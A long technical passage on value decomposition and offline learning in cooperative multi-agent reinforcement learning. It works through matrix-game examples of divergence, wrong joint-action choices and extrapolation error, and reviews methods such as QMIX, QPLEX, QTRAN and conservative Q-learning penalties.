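The best policy is for both agents to take action 1 every time, which is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. Let V be the highest estimated team value in the second state, and assume the estimate for the first state has settled at its true value of zero. The learning targets are then 1 + γV if both agents take action 1, γV if only one of them does, and 0 if neither does.

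A sum of utilities cannot match these four numbers. If the dataset contains every joint action equally often, the best fit for any cell is its row average plus its column average minus the average of the whole table. For the cell in which both agents take action 1, this gives

(1 + 2γV)/2 + (1 + 2γV)/2 − (1 + 3γV)/4 = 3/4 + (5γ/4)V.

This becomes the new V. For γ above 4/5, the factor 5γ/4 is greater than 1, so V grows with each refit, without limit. Starting from zero with γ = 0.99, V passes the true value of 100 on the 17th refit and reaches about 134,000 on the 50th. Wang and colleagues prove that V grows this way from any starting values. VDN with neural networks also diverged in this task.

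The cause is the zero in the bottom right cell. To lower that cell's estimate, the additive fit also has to raise the top left cell's estimate above its target, by (γV − 1)/4. When V is large, this excess is about a quarter of V, well above the 1.01% that would be enough for unlimited growth at γ = 0.99. In the crate game, an additive fit instead made the best cell's estimate too low. Whether a misfit raises or lowers the greedy estimate depends on the values in the other cells.

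Even when the discount factor lets the estimates settle, they can be wrong. At γ = 0.7, V approaches 6, although the true value is 3.33. The greedy actions are correct throughout, including at γ = 0.99. If the estimates start from zero, each refit gives both agents a higher utility for action 1 than for action 2, so the team would play perfectly while its estimates grew without limit. On a computer, the estimates would eventually become too large to represent, as Yang and colleagues saw happen to the estimated team value in one StarCraft run of a different method.

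### Data and value functions that restore convergence

The example diverges with data from agents that act at random. Wang and colleagues showed that data closer to the team's own greedy play can prevent this. They first derived the additive fit for any dataset in which the agents choose their actions independently. When all agents see the full state, agent i's new utility for an action is

Qᵢ(s, uᵢ) = E[y | s, uᵢ] − ((n − 1)/n) E[y | s],

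up to constants that cancel in the sum. The first term averages the target over the teammates' actions in the data, so it depends on how those teammates behaved.

Now let both agents in the example prefer action 1 and explore with probability ε. Each takes action 2 with probability q = ε/2. Putting the four targets into the formula gives the new estimate

V ← 1 − q² + γ(1 + q²)V.

The troublesome cell, where both agents take action 2, makes up only q² of the data. The estimates settle if γ(1 + q²) is below 1. The outcomes below are for γ = 0.99 and a true value of 100.

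| Exploration rate ε | Factor γ(1 + q²) | Long-run estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2375 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.0519 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 0.9999 | 9,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.9925 | 132.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.9906 | 106.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.9900 | 100.2 |

Wang and colleagues also found stable training at ε = 0.1 and 0.01 when they ran the example with fresh data for each refit. In this calculation, the common choice of ε = 0.05 still leaves an overestimate of 6.5 points, even though there is no noise to cause maximization bias. Real training usually starts with ε = 1, and the replay buffer keeps early episodes for a while, so the data can be less favourable than data collected at the current exploration rate.

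The general theorem assumes a unique optimal policy, unlimited data and observations that reveal the state. If ε is small enough, at least one set of additive estimates has optimal greedy actions and stays unchanged after a refit. If estimates start close enough to the true values of the optimal actions and their greedy policy is optimal, they also stay in that region. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training from an arbitrary start will reach it.

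The guarantee is stronger for a method that can represent every team value that satisfies IGM. Such a method can match the targets for all joint actions exactly, and fitted Q-iteration then converges to the optimal values from any initial values. This holds for data from any policy that gives every joint action some chance of occurring. QMIX would also fit the four targets in the example exactly, because for positive V the team value never falls when an agent switches from action 2 to action 1. But a method that can match any table of targets loses the noise reduction that comes from fitting 3,125 joint values with 25 utilities. The convergence theorem assumes exact fits to unlimited data, so it doesn't rule out the large overestimates that Pan and colleagues measured for QPLEX.

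Wang and colleagues compared these methods in StarCraft using fixed datasets that VDN had collected during earlier training. Across nine maps, QTRAN and QPLEX learned good policies from the data, while a newly trained VDN played poorly. This fits the theory, but the researchers measured how well the teams played rather than how accurate their values were, so VDN's poor results could come from diverging estimates or from additive values that stayed finite but ranked the joint actions wrongly.

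## When the decomposed value picks the wrong action

Greedy agents use only the order of their value estimates, so a team can choose the best actions even when those estimates are far too high. In the two-state example, VDN's estimates grew without limit while both agents kept choosing the best action. But a decomposition can also rank a poor joint action first, even with unlimited, noise-free data spread evenly over all joint actions.

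Son and colleagues designed a one-step game in which this happens.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is for both agents to play A, but if only one of them does, the team loses 12 points.

Suppose the team tries all nine joint actions equally often. Agent 1's average payoff is −5.33 for A and −4 for B or C, and the same is true of agent 2. The average of the whole table is −4.44. The least-squares fit of a sum is again the row average plus the column average minus the overall average:

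Q̂(A, A) = −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22

Q̂(A, B) = −5.33 − 4 + 4.44 = −4.89

Q̂(B, B) = −4 − 4 + 4.44 = −3.56.

Each agent therefore plays B or C, and the team earns 0 instead of 8. In *QPLEX*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) trained VDN on this game, and it learned values close to these. The highest estimate, −3.56, is below the 0 that the team earns, so correcting for overestimation would not help.

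A sum can express the right choice. If each agent has a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B and C, the sum is highest when both play A. More generally, when agents see the full state, some monotonic function always ranks an optimal joint action first (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020, *Weighted QMIX*). Least squares gives different utilities because it minimizes the error across all nine payoffs, eight of which belong to other joint actions.

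### Why a monotonic mixing network has the same difficulty

Rashid and colleagues noted in the original QMIX paper that the method cannot exactly represent values for which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. In this game, agent 1 should play A only if agent 2 does. If both agents' utilities rank A first, a monotonic function must value (A, B) at least as highly as (B, B), although the payoff is −12 for (A, B) and 0 for (B, B). If both rank A last, the function cannot value (A, A) above (A, B), although the payoff is 8 for (A, A) and −12 for (A, B).

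With A ranked first, the best monotonic fit assigns 8 to (A, A) and −6 to every other cell. Eight cells are off by 6, for a total squared error of 288. With A ranked last, the best fit assigns −8 to (A, A) and to the four cells worth −12, and the correct value of 0 to the rest, for a total squared error of 16² + 4 × 4² = 320. All other rankings also have errors above 288, so the exact monotonic fit would choose the right joint action, but only by a small margin.

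In the experiment by Son and colleagues, trained QMIX networks learned almost exactly the wrong compromise, the one with A ranked last. They valued (A, A) and the four cells worth −12 at −8.08, and the other cells at about 0. This is probably because A has the lowest average payoff, so early training lowers its utility, and gradient descent then settles into the nearest good fit. Rashid and colleagues present this game as one where even the exact best fit picks the wrong action, and they give −12 as the fitted value for those five cells. But that solution has a squared error of 400, so it cannot be the best fit.

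Their general claim is still correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also tested a version in which the reward for (A, A) is reduced to 4. The error with A ranked first remains 288, but the error with A ranked last falls to 204.8, so the exact monotonic fit now ranks the best joint action last.

### How the team's own behaviour changes the fit

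As in the crate game, the fit also depends on how often the team tries each joint action. Go back to the game with a payoff of 8, and suppose each agent independently plays A with probability p. An agent's average payoff is 20p − 12 for A and −12p for B or C, so an additive fit favours A only if

p > 12/32 = 0.375.

Uniform sampling gives p = 0.333, just below this threshold. These are also the averages that cause relative overgeneralization in independent learners. The fitted team values are

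Q̂(A, A) = 8 − 32(1 − p)² and Q̂(B, B) = −32p².

| Behaviour | p | Estimate for (A, A) | Estimate for (B, B) | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents prefer B, ε = 0.05 | 0.017 | −22.9 | −0.01 | B or C |
| Uniform | 0.333 | −6.2 | −3.6 | B or C |
| A half the time | 0.5 | 0 | −8 | A |
| Agents prefer A, ε = 0.05 | 0.967 | 7.96 | −29.9 | A |

The team plays perfectly in the last row even though the estimate for (B, B) is 30 points too low, but it misses the 8 points in the first row, where the estimate for the greedy joint action is nearly exact.

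Epsilon-greedy exploration cannot correct the wrong preference. Agents that prefer B play A with probability ε/3, which never exceeds one third. Agents that prefer A keep doing so while ε is below about 0.94. With exact fits, training that starts at ε = 1 therefore leads to B or C, and lowering ε only makes (A, A) look worse.

Zhang and colleagues use the same weighting to argue that teams undervalue the best joint action partly because they try it too rarely. In their method, each agent has a second network that raises its estimates readily and lowers them slowly. With probability ε, the agent uses these optimistic estimates to sample an action instead of choosing uniformly. The greedy action still comes from the ordinary utilities.

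In the game with a payoff of 8, this exploration led both VDN and QMIX to value (A, A) at 7.8 and choose it. QMIX's other estimates were all between −6.1 and −6.4, close to the exact monotonic fit with A ranked first. VDN's other estimates varied more. It valued (B, B) at −8.23 and (A, B), whose true payoff is −12, at −0.36, but these errors did not affect the greedy action.

Undersampling causes the wrong choice only when the value function is also restricted. A joint table would learn all nine payoffs correctly from a few tries of each. Lucky random rewards can also mislead the optimistic networks, as they do other optimistic learners. In a predator-prey game with a penalty for capturing alone, the new exploration helped both VDN and QMIX reach the highest returns, while ordinary QMIX learned to do nothing. But the QMIX version with the new exploration also took its learning targets from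 an extra, unrestricted joint network, so its gain may not come from exploration alone.

### Weighted QMIX: more weight on promising joint actions

Weighted QMIX leaves exploration unchanged and puts the weights directly into the loss. Its idealized form gives the best joint action a weight of 1 and every other joint action a smaller weight α. The table gives the weighted squared error of the two monotonic fits.

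| Payoff of (A, A) | Weight on other joint actions | Error with A ranked first | Error with A ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 288 | 320 |
| 4 | 1 | 288 | 204.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 28.8 | 73.1 |

A monotonic fit that ranks A first can match the value of (A, A) exactly, so its only errors are on joint actions with little weight. Rashid and colleagues prove that for any table of action values, the monotonic fit gives the best joint action the highest value if α is small enough.

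Finding that joint action to weight it would require the search that decomposition is meant to avoid. One practical version, optimistic weighting, therefore gives full weight to every joint action whose current estimate is below its target. The method also trains a second, unrestricted network to estimate the joint action value. The monotonic network selects the next joint action, and the unrestricted network provides that action's value for the learning target. With exact fits over all states and joint actions, this procedure converges to the optimal policy.

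With random rewards, optimistic weighting overvalues actions that sometimes give high rewards by chance, as hysteretic Q-learning does, because the neural version compares each estimate with a single sampled target. If a joint action gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability and α is 0.1, an estimate fitted without constraints settles at 9.09 instead of the true mean of 5, and the team would prefer that joint action to one that always gives 8. Later learning targets use the unrestricted network, so they don't include the inflated estimate, but the wrong choice of action still affects them.

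In a predator-prey game with eight agents and a penalty of 2 for capturing alone, both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the task faster than QTRAN, while QMIX never reached a positive score. Both versions were also more robust than QMIX to long exploration in several StarCraft battles, but they did worse than QMIX on the map "corridor" with a long exploration schedule. Changing the unrestricted network's architecture improved their results considerably, so that network was at least part of the problem.

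### QTRAN: a sum that only has to agree at the top

QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value Q and a separate sum of utilities Q′. When the agents see the full state, it requires

Q′(ū) = Q(ū) at the greedy joint action ū, and Q′(u) ≥ Q(u) everywhere else.

These conditions are enough for the right choice. Since ū consists of each agent's highest-utility action, no joint action has a higher sum, and therefore

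Q(u) ≤ Q′(u) ≤ Q′(ū) = Q(ū).

With partial observations, the method adds a correction to Q′ that depends on the agents' histories but not on their actions.

In the matrix game, Son and colleagues found that the sum gave (A, A) its correct value of 8.00 but gave (A, B) a value of 6.13, which is 18 points too high. The conditions allow this overestimate. It is harmless because (A, A) still ranks first and the learning targets use Q, which had learned the payoffs almost exactly.

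This freedom can leave such small gaps between good and bad joint actions that a slight error changes their ranking. In a larger game with 21 actions per agent, all the sums in the basic version were close to the maximum. A stricter variant, QTRAN-alt, widened the gaps by requiring the sum to match the joint value for at least one of an agent's actions, whatever its teammates do. In predator-prey with four agents and a penalty of 1.5, the basic version never reached a positive score, while QTRAN-alt kept improving.

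QTRAN also enforces its conditions only through penalties in the loss, so a trained network may violate them. Wang and colleagues found that QTRAN solved their matrix games but had the worst overall results of the methods they compared on 17 StarCraft maps. They suggest that poor greedy actions by individual agents also gave it poor training data. Amato adds that QTRAN's proofs show that the method satisfies IGM, but not that it can represent every team value that does.

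### QPLEX: a fuller class that keeps IGM

QPLEX builds IGM into the network. For each agent, it calculates an advantage Aᵢ, which is the utility of an action minus that agent's highest utility. An advantage is therefore zero for the agent's best action and negative for worse ones. The team value is

Q_tot(τ, u) = V(τ) + λ₁(τ, u)A₁ + … + λₙ(τ, u)Aₙ,

where V is the value of the greedy joint action and every weight λᵢ is positive. If all agents take their best actions, the advantages are zero and Q_tot equals V. If any agent switches to a worse action, Q_tot falls.

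Because the weights can depend on the whole joint action, the size of that fall is unrestricted. In the matrix game, V can be 8 and each agent's advantage can be 0 for A and −1 for B and C. The payoff for (A, B) is 20 below V, so agent 2's weight there is 20. The payoff for (B, B) is 8 below V, so a weight of 4 for each agent is enough. The trained network learned all nine payoffs to within about 0.2.

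Wang and colleagues prove that QPLEX, with large enough networks, can represent any team value that satisfies IGM. On the 17 StarCraft maps, QPLEX's average win rate was at least 10 percentage points above the other methods'. Weighted QMIX performed about as well as QMIX overall. A larger network for QPLEX's weights learned faster in a matrix game, but Wang and colleagues used a small one in StarCraft because complex networks are harder to train.

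A method that can represent the right values may still fail to learn them. QPLEX, for example, failed along with QMIX in the predator-prey game of Rashid and colleagues. One possible reason is that QPLEX cannot value the best joint action above the greedy one until the agents' utilities stop favouring the wrong actions. Similarly, QMIX can represent the targets in the two-state example, but its trained networks diverged there, while QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX converged.

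### How well factored networks rank joint actions

Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured value errors and rankings in one-step games with six agents. They compared a joint network with sums over single agents (VDN), pairs or triples. Two of their games were a climbing game with one best joint action and Aloha, in which neighbouring agents can interfere. The table gives averages over ten runs.

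| Team value | Climbing: value lost | Climbing: correct ranks (of 729) | Aloha: value lost | Aloha: correct ranks (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint network | 2.70 | 727 | 0 | 51 |
| Sum over single agents | 3.00 | 726 | 6.00 | 27 |
| Sum over all pairs | 0 | 729 | 0 | 42 |
| Sum over all triples | 3.00 | 726 | 0 | 64 |

In the climbing game, VDN ranked 726 of 729 joint actions correctly but chose the wrong one. Factoring the value over triples of agents gave a lower mean squared error than factoring it over pairs (0.17 against 0.25), but the triples missed the best joint action, where their squared error was 70.8 against 7.9 for the pairs. The joint network usually missed it too, although it can represent any payoffs, so its failure must come from training. In Aloha, the same network misranked 13 joint actions without losing any reward.

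In the climbing game, factoring the value over pairs of agents takes 135 numbers (15 pairs × 9 joint actions per pair), compared with 729 for a joint table. In Aloha, factoring over triples takes 160 numbers (20 triples × 8 joint actions per triple), more than the 64 in a joint table. Castellini and colleagues also found games in which every factorization chose the worst possible joint action.

Pairwise terms also make it harder for agents to act separately. If the team value depends on how an agent's action combines with a teammate's, the agent cannot find its part of the best joint action from its own utilities alone. The agents have to search together, usually by exchanging messages. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) note in *Action-Graph Policies* that this search is NP-hard for general networks of pairs.

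### Can an exact decomposition still mislead?

Gupta and colleagues also claim that a decomposition can represent the team's values exactly while separate greedy agents are unable to carry out the best joint action. Their proof uses this game:

| | Agent 2: action 0 | Agent 2: action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 1: action 1 | 0 | 2 |

In one example, each agent has a utility of 0 for action 0 and 1 for action 1, and a pairwise term adds 3 for (0, 0), −2 when the actions differ and 0 for (1, 1). Both agents greedily choose action 1, so they receive 2 instead of the 3 they would get from (0, 0). As written, the terms sum to −1 when the actions differ, but the total should be 0. Changing −2 to −1 fixes this.

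The larger problem is that these utilities violate IGM. The pairwise term makes (0, 0) the best joint action, but both utilities favour action 1. Swapping the utilities, so that action 0 has 1 and action 1 has 0, also gives an exact decomposition if the pairwise term is 1 for (0, 0), −1 when the actions differ and 2 for (1, 1). Greedy agents then choose (0, 0). The example does not show that separate agents cannot carry out the best joint action, because two agents that always take action 0 do so without coordinating. Even VDN would choose (0, 0) if trained on uniform data, because action 0 has an average payoff of 1.5 and action 1 has an average of 1.

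The proof shows that a decomposition can fit the joint value exactly and still lead agents to the wrong action if it includes terms that they ignore when they act. No example could show this for a decomposition that satisfies IGM, which by definition requires the agents' individual best actions to form the best joint action.

The paper's experiments concern a different limit, the information each agent has. In one game, each of six agents sees a private random number between 0 and 1, and only the two agents with the highest numbers should act. If every agent acts when its number exceeds 2/3, the team succeeds 32.9% of the time, which Gupta and colleagues give as the limit for independent policies. QMIX succeeded in 23.2% of episodes and action-graph policies in 95.7%. Action-graph policies let agents exchange information about their observations and available actions before they choose, so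 they can compare their private numbers. When the researchers removed the links between agents, performance fell to about the level of the independent methods.

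## Joint actions the team has never tried, and conservative penalties

In the matrix games so far, the team had tried every joint action, and some decompositions chose badly because they could not fit all the payoffs. Larger teams never try most of their joint actions, so the value function has to extrapolate to them. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) uses the term extrapolation error for errors in the estimated value of actions that the training data rarely or never contain. These errors enter through the learning target, which takes its reward and next state from a recorded step but its next action from the current policy. The policy may choose an action that the team has never tried in that state.

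Unlike noise, extrapolation error does not average out, because more samples of the recorded actions give no information about the missing one.

### A two-agent example

Suppose a dataset contains three of the four joint actions in this game.

| | Agent 2: action 0 | Agent 2: action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Agent 1: action 1 | 6 | −10 (never tried) |

A sum of utilities can match the three recorded payoffs exactly, and this fixes its prediction for the fourth:

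Q̂(1, 1) = 6 + 6 − 0 = 12.

Both agents therefore choose action 1, and the team receives −10, which is 22 points below the estimate of 12. If the payoffs also had noise with a standard deviation of 10, the estimate would have a standard error of 1.7 after 100 samples of each recorded joint action and 0.17 after 10,000. More samples of those joint actions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the 22-point overestimation.

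A monotonic mixing network leads to the same choice. To fit the recorded payoffs, it must assign a higher value to (1, 0) than to (0, 0), so agent 1's utility must be higher for action 1 than for action 0. The same is true of agent 2. Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) therefore raises agent 2's utility and leaves agent 1's unchanged, so the estimate for (1, 1) must be at least 6. The data don't limit how far above 6 it can go.

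A table with a separate value for each joint action would leave (1, 1) at its initial value. If that value is 0, a team acting greedily picks one of the joint actions worth 6. The decomposition creates the overestimate by treating two changes that are each good alone as if they were also good together. Independent learners would also choose (1, 1) if the three recorded joint actions were equally common, because each agent's payoff averages 6 for action 1 and 3 for action 0.

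Extrapolation can also underestimate values. In the crate game, a sum fitted to the payoffs 0, 1 and 1 predicts 2 for lifting together, whose true value is 8. But taking the maximum still favours overestimates.

### Why it matters who collects the data

A team that is still acting in its environment would try (1, 1), receive −10 and lower its estimate. Offline learning uses a fixed dataset and collects no new experience, so the team cannot correct its estimate this way.

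Fujimoto and colleagues isolated this effect with a simulated one-legged robot. Two learners used the same algorithm and trained on the same growing store of experience, but only one controlled the robot. The other performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first learner's stayed stable. In another test, a learner trained on a million recorded steps from an expert soon began selecting actions the expert had not taken, and its estimates diverged too.

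Even if a dataset covers each agent's actions well, it may contain few examples of some joint actions. If n agents acted independently, and each agent's greedy action makes up a share p of its recorded actions, then the greedy joint action makes up pⁿ of the data.

| p | 1 agent | 2 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
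| 0.2 | 20% | 4% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |

Coverage can be even worse if the agents did not act independently. In the two-agent game with equally common records, each agent takes action 1 a third of the time. If they chose independently, (1, 1) would make up a ninth of the data, but it never occurs.

In *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shao, Qu and colleagues (2023) built a small test with five agents, three states and three actions per agent. Their dataset held 1,000 samples, all with rewards above 80% of the maximum. QMIX's value estimates grew exponentially on these data, and the team it trained performed poorly.

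### The Conservative Q-Learning loss

The best-known remedy comes from single-agent learning. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual squared error. With a for the recorded action and a′ for any possible action, the loss, averaged over the data, is

α [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + ½ [Q(s, a) − y]².

- The log-sum-exp term runs over all possible actions and is close to the highest estimate. For values of 0, 6, 6 and 12 it is 12.005. Minimizing it pushes down whichever action currently looks best.
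- The term −Q(s, a) pushes up the values of actions in the data, so the penalty doesn't simply lower everything.
- The squared error fits the learning target y.
- The factor α, which is not a learning rate here, sets the strength of the penalty.

The lower bound is easiest to derive for a table and for a version of the loss that replaces the log-sum-exp with the average estimate under the current policy π. Let β(a) be the share of action a in the data for one state. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(a) to zero gives

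α [π(a) − β(a)] + β(a) [Q(a) − y(a)] = 0,

and therefore

Q(a) = y(a) − α [π(a)/β(a) − 1].

The estimate falls below its target if the policy takes the action more often than the data do, and rises above it if the policy takes it less often. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the reduction is α times

D = Σ π(a)²/β(a) − 1.

This quantity, D, equals the sum of (π(a) − β(a))²/β(a), so it is never negative and is zero only if the policy matches the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies it as the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the two. Each round of updates subtracts αD from the policy's estimated value, and through bootstrapping these reductions total αD/(1 − γ) if D is the same in every state. With exact targets, the estimated value is therefore never above the true value. If the targets contain sampling error, α has to exceed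 a threshold to guarantee this, and the threshold falls as the dataset grows.

The bound covers the policy's average value, not the value of each action. The derivation also assumes that every action occurs in the data. An untried action has no squared error to balance the penalty, so training pushes its table entry down without limit.

Kumar and colleagues compared estimates with actual returns on three datasets for the one-legged robot. Conservative Q-Learning's estimates were between 7 and 43 points too low. Taking the minimum over 20 value networks, a common way to reduce maximization bias, left estimates between about 2,500 and 885,000 points too high. All 20 networks extrapolated to the same actions missing from the data.

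### What the penalty does to a sum of utilities

In the two-agent game, training a joint table with this loss keeps lowering the estimate for (1, 1), so the team eventually chooses a joint action worth 6, whatever the value of α. A sum of utilities can't lower that estimate without also changing the estimates for other joint actions.

Write c for the estimate of (0, 0) and d for the amount by which it rises when either agent switches to action 1. If the three recorded joint actions are equally common, setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives c = 4 − 2d/3 and

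α [1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) − 1/3] = (2 − d/3)/3.

| α | Estimate for (0, 0) | Estimate for (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Estimate for (1, 1) | Team receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 | −10 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.1 | −10 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Depends on how ties break |
| Above 4 | Highest | Lower | Lowest | 0 |

At α = 1, the penalty reduces the overestimate by nearly six points, but the greedy action is still (1, 1). Stronger penalties change the greedy action's payoff from −10 directly to 0, and no setting makes the team choose a joint action worth 6. The loss is symmetric in the agents, so they end up with identical utilities and make the same choice.

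### Joint and individual penalties

For a deterministic policy, D is 1/β − 1, where β is the share of the greedy action in the data. With five agents, five actions each and uniform data, the greedy joint action has a share of 1/3,125, so D is 3,124. For a single agent's action, D is 5 − 1 = 4, which sums to 20 over the five agents. If the agents act independently both in the data and under the policy, D + 1 for the joint action is the product of the individual agents' values of D + 1.

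| Share p of each agent's greedy action | Joint penalty, 5 agents | Penalty per agent | Sum over 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 3,124 | 4 | 20 |

The joint penalty is nearly the reciprocal of the coverage pⁿ. The standard error of an average return grows only with the square root of that reciprocal, so in states with little coverage the penalty can far exceed any plausible error. In the earlier example of 100,000 samples from five robots, the bias of a joint table was about 6.3, and an α of 0.002 would make the joint penalty about as large. In a state where p is 0.9, however, the same α would subtract only 0.0014, so a single setting can hardly suit both states.

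These figures assume a table over joint actions. If the team value is instead a sum of utilities and the data are uniform, a penalty on the joint action lowers each agent's utility for its greedy action by 4α relative to that agent's average. The estimate for the greedy joint action then falls by 20α instead of 3,124α. The exponential growth is therefore a problem for joint tables and flexible joint networks, but not for plain sums. The size of the penalty also matters for Greedy UnMixing, which combines a conservative penalty with a gradual shift from the team value to individual values.

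Shao and colleagues designed Counterfactual Conservative Q-Learning, or CFCQL, to avoid the exponential penalty while keeping a team value. Its loss replaces one agent's recorded action at a time, keeps the teammates' recorded actions, and takes a weighted average of the agents' penalties. Because the weights sum to 1, the five-agent penalty in the example is 4, not 20. Agents whose policies differ more from the data can get more weight.

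If every action of every agent has a probability of at least ε in the data, their theorem limits the return lost to the penalty to

α(1/ε − 1)/(1 − γ) for CFCQL and α(1/εⁿ − 1)/(1 − γ) for the joint penalty,

with the same additional sampling error in both cases. These are worst-case guarantees, so they do not show that a joint penalty must do badly. They also assume that the agents acted independently in the data.

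One experiment varied the number of agents in a task where they must space themselves evenly along a line, using 1,000 recorded runs of an expert team. As the team grew, performance with the joint penalty dropped sharply, while performance with CFCQL stayed roughly stable.

### Keeping untried actions out of the target

Another option is to build learning targets only from actions in the data. Implicit constraint Q-learning (ICQ), which Yang, Ma and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this with a weighted average. As *Oryx* (2025) describes it, the next-state value is the average of Q over recorded next actions, weighted in proportion to exp(Q/T). The temperature T controls how strongly the average favours high values. For the three recorded joint actions in the example and T = 2, the average is 5.85. It can never exceed 6, so the false value of 12 cannot enter the target. The multi-agent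 version applies this idea to a sum of utilities. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) presents another single-agent method that never uses the value of an untried action during training.

Even with a sound target, the agents still choose their actions separately. If each agent imitates its own part of the weighted joint actions, each takes action 1 49% of the time, and both take it together 24% of the time. The team would then earn 0.6 on average, although the recorded joint actions earn an average of 4.

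Pan, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Plan Better Amid Conservatism*, found a further problem in how agents search for good actions. They gave each agent its own conservative value function in a task where agents must cover separate landmarks. The improvement over the recorded behaviour shrank greatly as the team grew from one agent to five, but it did not shrink in a version that needed no cooperation. They attribute the decline to policy networks getting stuck at local peaks of the value function, because one badly trained agent can then spoil the result for the whole team.

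OMAR keeps the individual penalties but changes how it searches for actions with high estimated values. For each agent, it samples several actions, moves the sampling distribution towards those with higher estimates, and repeats. It then trains the policy partly to raise the estimated value of its actions and partly to imitate the best action found. OMAR depends on the penalties because a wider search for high estimates would be risky if untried actions had inflated values.

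Shao and colleagues compared these approaches in StarCraft II. The table gives average win rates over five runs for some of their 16 datasets. Imitation means copying the recorded actions without learning any values.

| Battle and data | Imitation | ICQ | OMAR | Joint penalty | CFCQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, expert | 97% | 93% | 95% | 58% | 99% |
| 2s3z, mixed | 44% | 85% | 60% | 67% | 84% |
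| 3s_vs_5z, mixed | 21% | 10% | 0% | 17% | 60% |
| 5m_vs_6m, expert | 82% | 72% | 33% | 1% | 84% |
| 5m_vs_6m, mixed | 21% | 67% | 10% | 1% | 76% |
| 6h_vs_8z, medium | 40% | 19% | 4% | 1% | 41% |

CFCQL did best or nearly best throughout, but with expert data its lead over plain imitation was small. Its lead was much larger on the mixed datasets, which are a better test of learned values. Implicit Q-Learning matched CFCQL's 76% win rate on the mixed data for 5m_vs_6m but won only 19% of games on the mixed data for 2s3z.

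Teams trained on expert data with the joint penalty won 58% of battles in 2s3z and 1% in 5m_vs_6m. Both teams have five units, so team size can't fully explain the penalty's failures. Win rates also don't show how close any method's estimates were to the true values.

OMAR did better with continuous actions. In a task where agents navigate to landmarks, methods were scored on a scale where the expert scores 100. With expert data, OMAR scored 114.9, CFCQL 112 and the joint penalty 12.2, but with data from random behaviour, OMAR scored 34.4 and CFCQL 62.2.

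### Data that mix several ways of coordinating

Individual penalties can miss joint actions that are missing from the data because the recorded agents coordinated. Suppose that in a dataset for the two robots in the aisle, both kept left in half the runs and both kept right in the other half. If each robot independently chooses left or right with equal probability, its policy matches its own data and its individual penalty is zero, but the robots block each other half the time. A joint penalty would detect this, because the data contain no run in which the robots kept to different sides.

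Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition*, regard this as a fundamental difficulty of offline learning for teams, because cooperative tasks often have several good joint policies and datasets mix them with poor ones. *Cooperative Policy Agreement* calls the result policy mismatch, meaning that individual actions from different optimal joint actions combine into a bad joint action.

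The problem remains even if all the values are correct. Many offline methods improve each agent's policy against its teammates' recorded actions. Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues call this approach "Best Response Under Data" in *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*, and use two-player games to show how it can fail.

The example with the untried joint action also shows this. Suppose both agents know that (1, 1) is worth −10, and each sees that its teammate took action 0 in a fraction q of the data. Each agent then expects 6q − 10(1 − q) from action 1 and 6(1 − q) from action 0. If q is above 73%, both agents switch to action 1 and receive −10.

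CFCQL's version for continuous actions also updates each agent against its teammates' recorded actions, which Shao and colleagues found critical to its performance. The penalty covers changes by one agent at a time, so the value estimates are unreliable when several agents change their actions at once. Updating all the agents against those estimates could lead to a bad policy.

### Mixing networks without new data

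Most offline methods for teams have used a plain sum or an undivided joint network, because learned mixing networks tend to be unstable. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2026) found that, on expert data for a simulated ant robot, estimates from individual value functions and from a sum stabilized, while those from a mixing network grew exponentially. Policy updates made the growth worse, because larger estimates produced larger updates, and the new actions were then used to compute the targets.

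Their remedy rescales the values in each training batch by that batch's average and spread, treating both as constants when computing the gradient, so a general rise in the estimates no longer enlarges the updates. The researchers designed the rescaling to leave the solution of the learning equation unchanged, so it should stop runaway growth but not supply the missing information about an untried joint action. The way agents learn their policies matters more for that problem. Imitating recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones, worked well with mixing networks. A method that let policies drift slightly outside the data, which can help a single agent, severely damaged team performance.

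### When the team can still explore

New experience should correct extrapolation error, but Li, Xie and Lu showed in *Revisiting Cooperative Off-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that large teams can't rely on this. For each update, they checked whether the next state and the joint action in the learning target occurred together in the replay buffer. The share of missing pairs soon fell to about zero with one agent but stayed substantial in larger teams. Trying every joint action of five agents with ten actions each would take over a million uniform samples in a single state.

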